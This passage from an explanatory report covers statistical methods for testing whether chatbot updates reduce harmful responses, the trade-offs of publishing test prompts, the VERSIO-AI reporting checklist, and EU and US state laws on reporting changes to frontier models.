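| 2% | 1% | 2,319 |

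Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of responses required. Detecting a change in a rare harm also takes many responses, even when an update halves its rate. With 120 responses per version, as in CCDH's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, a real fall in the failure rate from 40 to 30 per cent would be statistically significant only about 37 per cent of the time. Comparing the two versions' answers prompt by prompt can reduce the number required if both tend to fail on the same prompts.

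A developer may instead claim that a failure no longer happens. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.01, so 300 tests without a failure support a rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit, so supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

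Even a 1 per cent rate of harmful responses may be too high for a widely used product. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 1 per cent of them received a harmful response, that would be 15 people a week for every million users. The test result applies to these users only if the test prompts resemble what they write.

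### Why turns in one conversation are not independent

These calculations assume that responses are independent, which is false within a conversation because the chatbot bases each reply on everything before it. A model that has accepted a user's delusion in its fifth reply will probably support it in the sixth, and one that has recognised a crisis will probably remain careful. Twenty replies from one conversation therefore contain less information than 20 replies from separate conversations.

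Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of replies in each conversation, and the correlation *ρ* measures how similar the scores within a conversation are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than scores from different conversations, and 1 when they are all the same. Suppose testers score 300 replies from 15 conversations of 20 replies each, and *ρ* is 0.5. The design effect is 10.5, so the 300 replies give about as much information as 29 independent ones. If none is harmful, they support a failure rate below roughly 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if all 300 were independent. With the same correlation, detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent would take about 187 conversations (3,740 replies) with each version.

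Testers can avoid the problem by giving each conversation one score, such as whether it contained any harmful reply, and counting conversations. Similarly, three hundred safe answers from repeated runs of one prompt are good evidence about that prompt but provide little evidence about other wordings.

### Publishing or withholding the prompts

Publishing the prompts lets other researchers repeat a test and question its scoring. It also gives people who want harmful answers a list of requests that have worked, and it lets developers train their models to pass the test. GAO withheld its prompts because they could be misused.

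Keeping all the prompts private reduces both risks, but readers then cannot judge whether the questions were fair. The protection also weakens with use, because a developer receives every prompt that testers send to its app or API and could find them in its records. Testers can be certain that a held-out set is new to the developer only the first time they use it. After that, they have to trust that nobody has trained on it, or write new questions.

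A trusted third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, could hold the prompts and run them on each new version. This allows independent replication without making the prompts public. Readers would then have to trust that the organisation is competent and free from pressure. The organisation would also need the developer's help to test retired versions, and a leak would expose the whole collection.

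Testers can also release a random sample of the prompts, such as a tenth, so that readers can see how difficult the questions were and how scorers applied the rules. Testers who choose the sample by hand may pick the examples that best support their case. Testers have to drop the released prompts from later tests, and on dangerous subjects they may need to describe some prompts only in general terms.

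The best way to share test prompts depends on their subject. A prompt written as if by a person in distress is usually of little use to an attacker, so the main danger in publishing it is that developers will train to the test. Publishing a sample and holding out the rest would work well for these prompts. Prompts that helped to produce attack plans should go to a third party, because even a small sample could be harmful.

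Developers still need to see some failures to repair them. If 200 prompts have produced harmful answers, testers could give the developer 100 chosen at random and use the other 100 to check the repair. They should also rerun the second 100 on the old version, because some of the original failures will have happened by chance.

Whichever arrangement testers choose, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the full set of prompts. This is a short code, computed from the text, that changes if anyone alters a word. The code doesn't reveal the prompts, but it lets a third party confirm later that the testers didn't change them after seeing the answers.

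### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Reporting standards already exist for clinical trials, prediction models and diagnostic studies that use AI. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of them fits the most common kind of test, in which researchers put questions to a named model that anyone can use. Their own proposal, VERSIO-AI version 1.2, has 13 items:

| Subject | What a paper should report |
|---|---|
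| Identity of the model | The exact version identifier the provider gives; the provider and access method; the dates of access or testing |
| Tier and comparison | The model's tier within its family and the reason for choosing it; whether the claims concern the frontier, deployed systems or one tier; any comparator and its version |
| Settings | Reasoning mode; reasoning effort; tools and retrieval; surrounding software and use of several turns; prompting strategy |
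| Evaluation and conclusions | Sampling settings and number of runs per item; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, makes claims that don't fit the model's tier, or leaves out whether reasoning was on for a model with a reasoning mode. They estimate that two sentences in the methods section would cover all this. But in the checklist's companion specification, the grounds for rejection are a missing version or a missing test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules.

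The companion rule, to report the test date, is more useful for disputes about safety updates. A paper can report an exact identifier that ends in "latest" without showing which model was tested. A test date at least shows whether each update came before or after the test.

VERSIO-AI is a draft list of 13 items to report in papers about capability, with a 60-day comment period. The items do not include blind scoring, the account's registered age or the state of the product's filters. A team could therefore report all 13 and still have scorers who knew which version was supposed to be better.

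### What the law requires

None of the main new laws on advanced AI models requires a developer to publish a comparison of old and new versions. Several require a new report after a large enough change, but these laws concern catastrophic or systemic risks.

| Rule | In force | New report after a change | Names the version | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Yes, under the code, if the change undermines the earlier risk assessment | Yes, under the code, in a report to the regulator | Systemic risks |
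| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Yes, if "substantially modified" | No, only a release date | Catastrophic risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, if "substantially modified" | No, only a release date | Catastrophic risks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Yes, if "substantially modified" | No, only a release date | Catastrophic risks |

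California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central part of SB 53, requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, use almost the same wording.

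A release date is a poor substitute for a version identifier when a model changes under the same name. It is also unclear which changes require a new report. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois does not define a "substantial" modification. In all three states, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Under such a rule, a developer might well have treated the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as minor, because it changed how the model responded to users without obviously affecting any catastrophic risk.

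New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A bad answer to a suicidal user is far outside this definition. Even GAO's scenarios appear to be outside it, since conventional explosives are not among the listed weapons and a person would have directed the attack on the grid.

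The definition also excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, and GAO acknowledged that many of the details it obtained were already online. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a similar exemption.

All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition doesn't cover a claim that a chatbot now responds better to people in distress. General consumer-protection law may apply to such a claim if it is deceptive, but that is different from a duty to publish the evidence behind it.

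From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law but does not have to retest the chatbot. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims", which would make reports on successive models easier to compare.

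California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. A developer may pay such an organisation, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to use one, but the law gives them an incentive, because an audit that follows the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

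The EU's rules come closest to requiring named versions and renewed assessments. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. If a model poses systemic risks, the developer must also carry out and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on each model, describing the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ.

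Under the code, a developer must update this report if a change undermines its earlier reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. But the full reports go to the regulator, and the public receives a summary only where one is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The code also focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer could comply fully without publishing how the old and new versions of its model respond to a person in distress.
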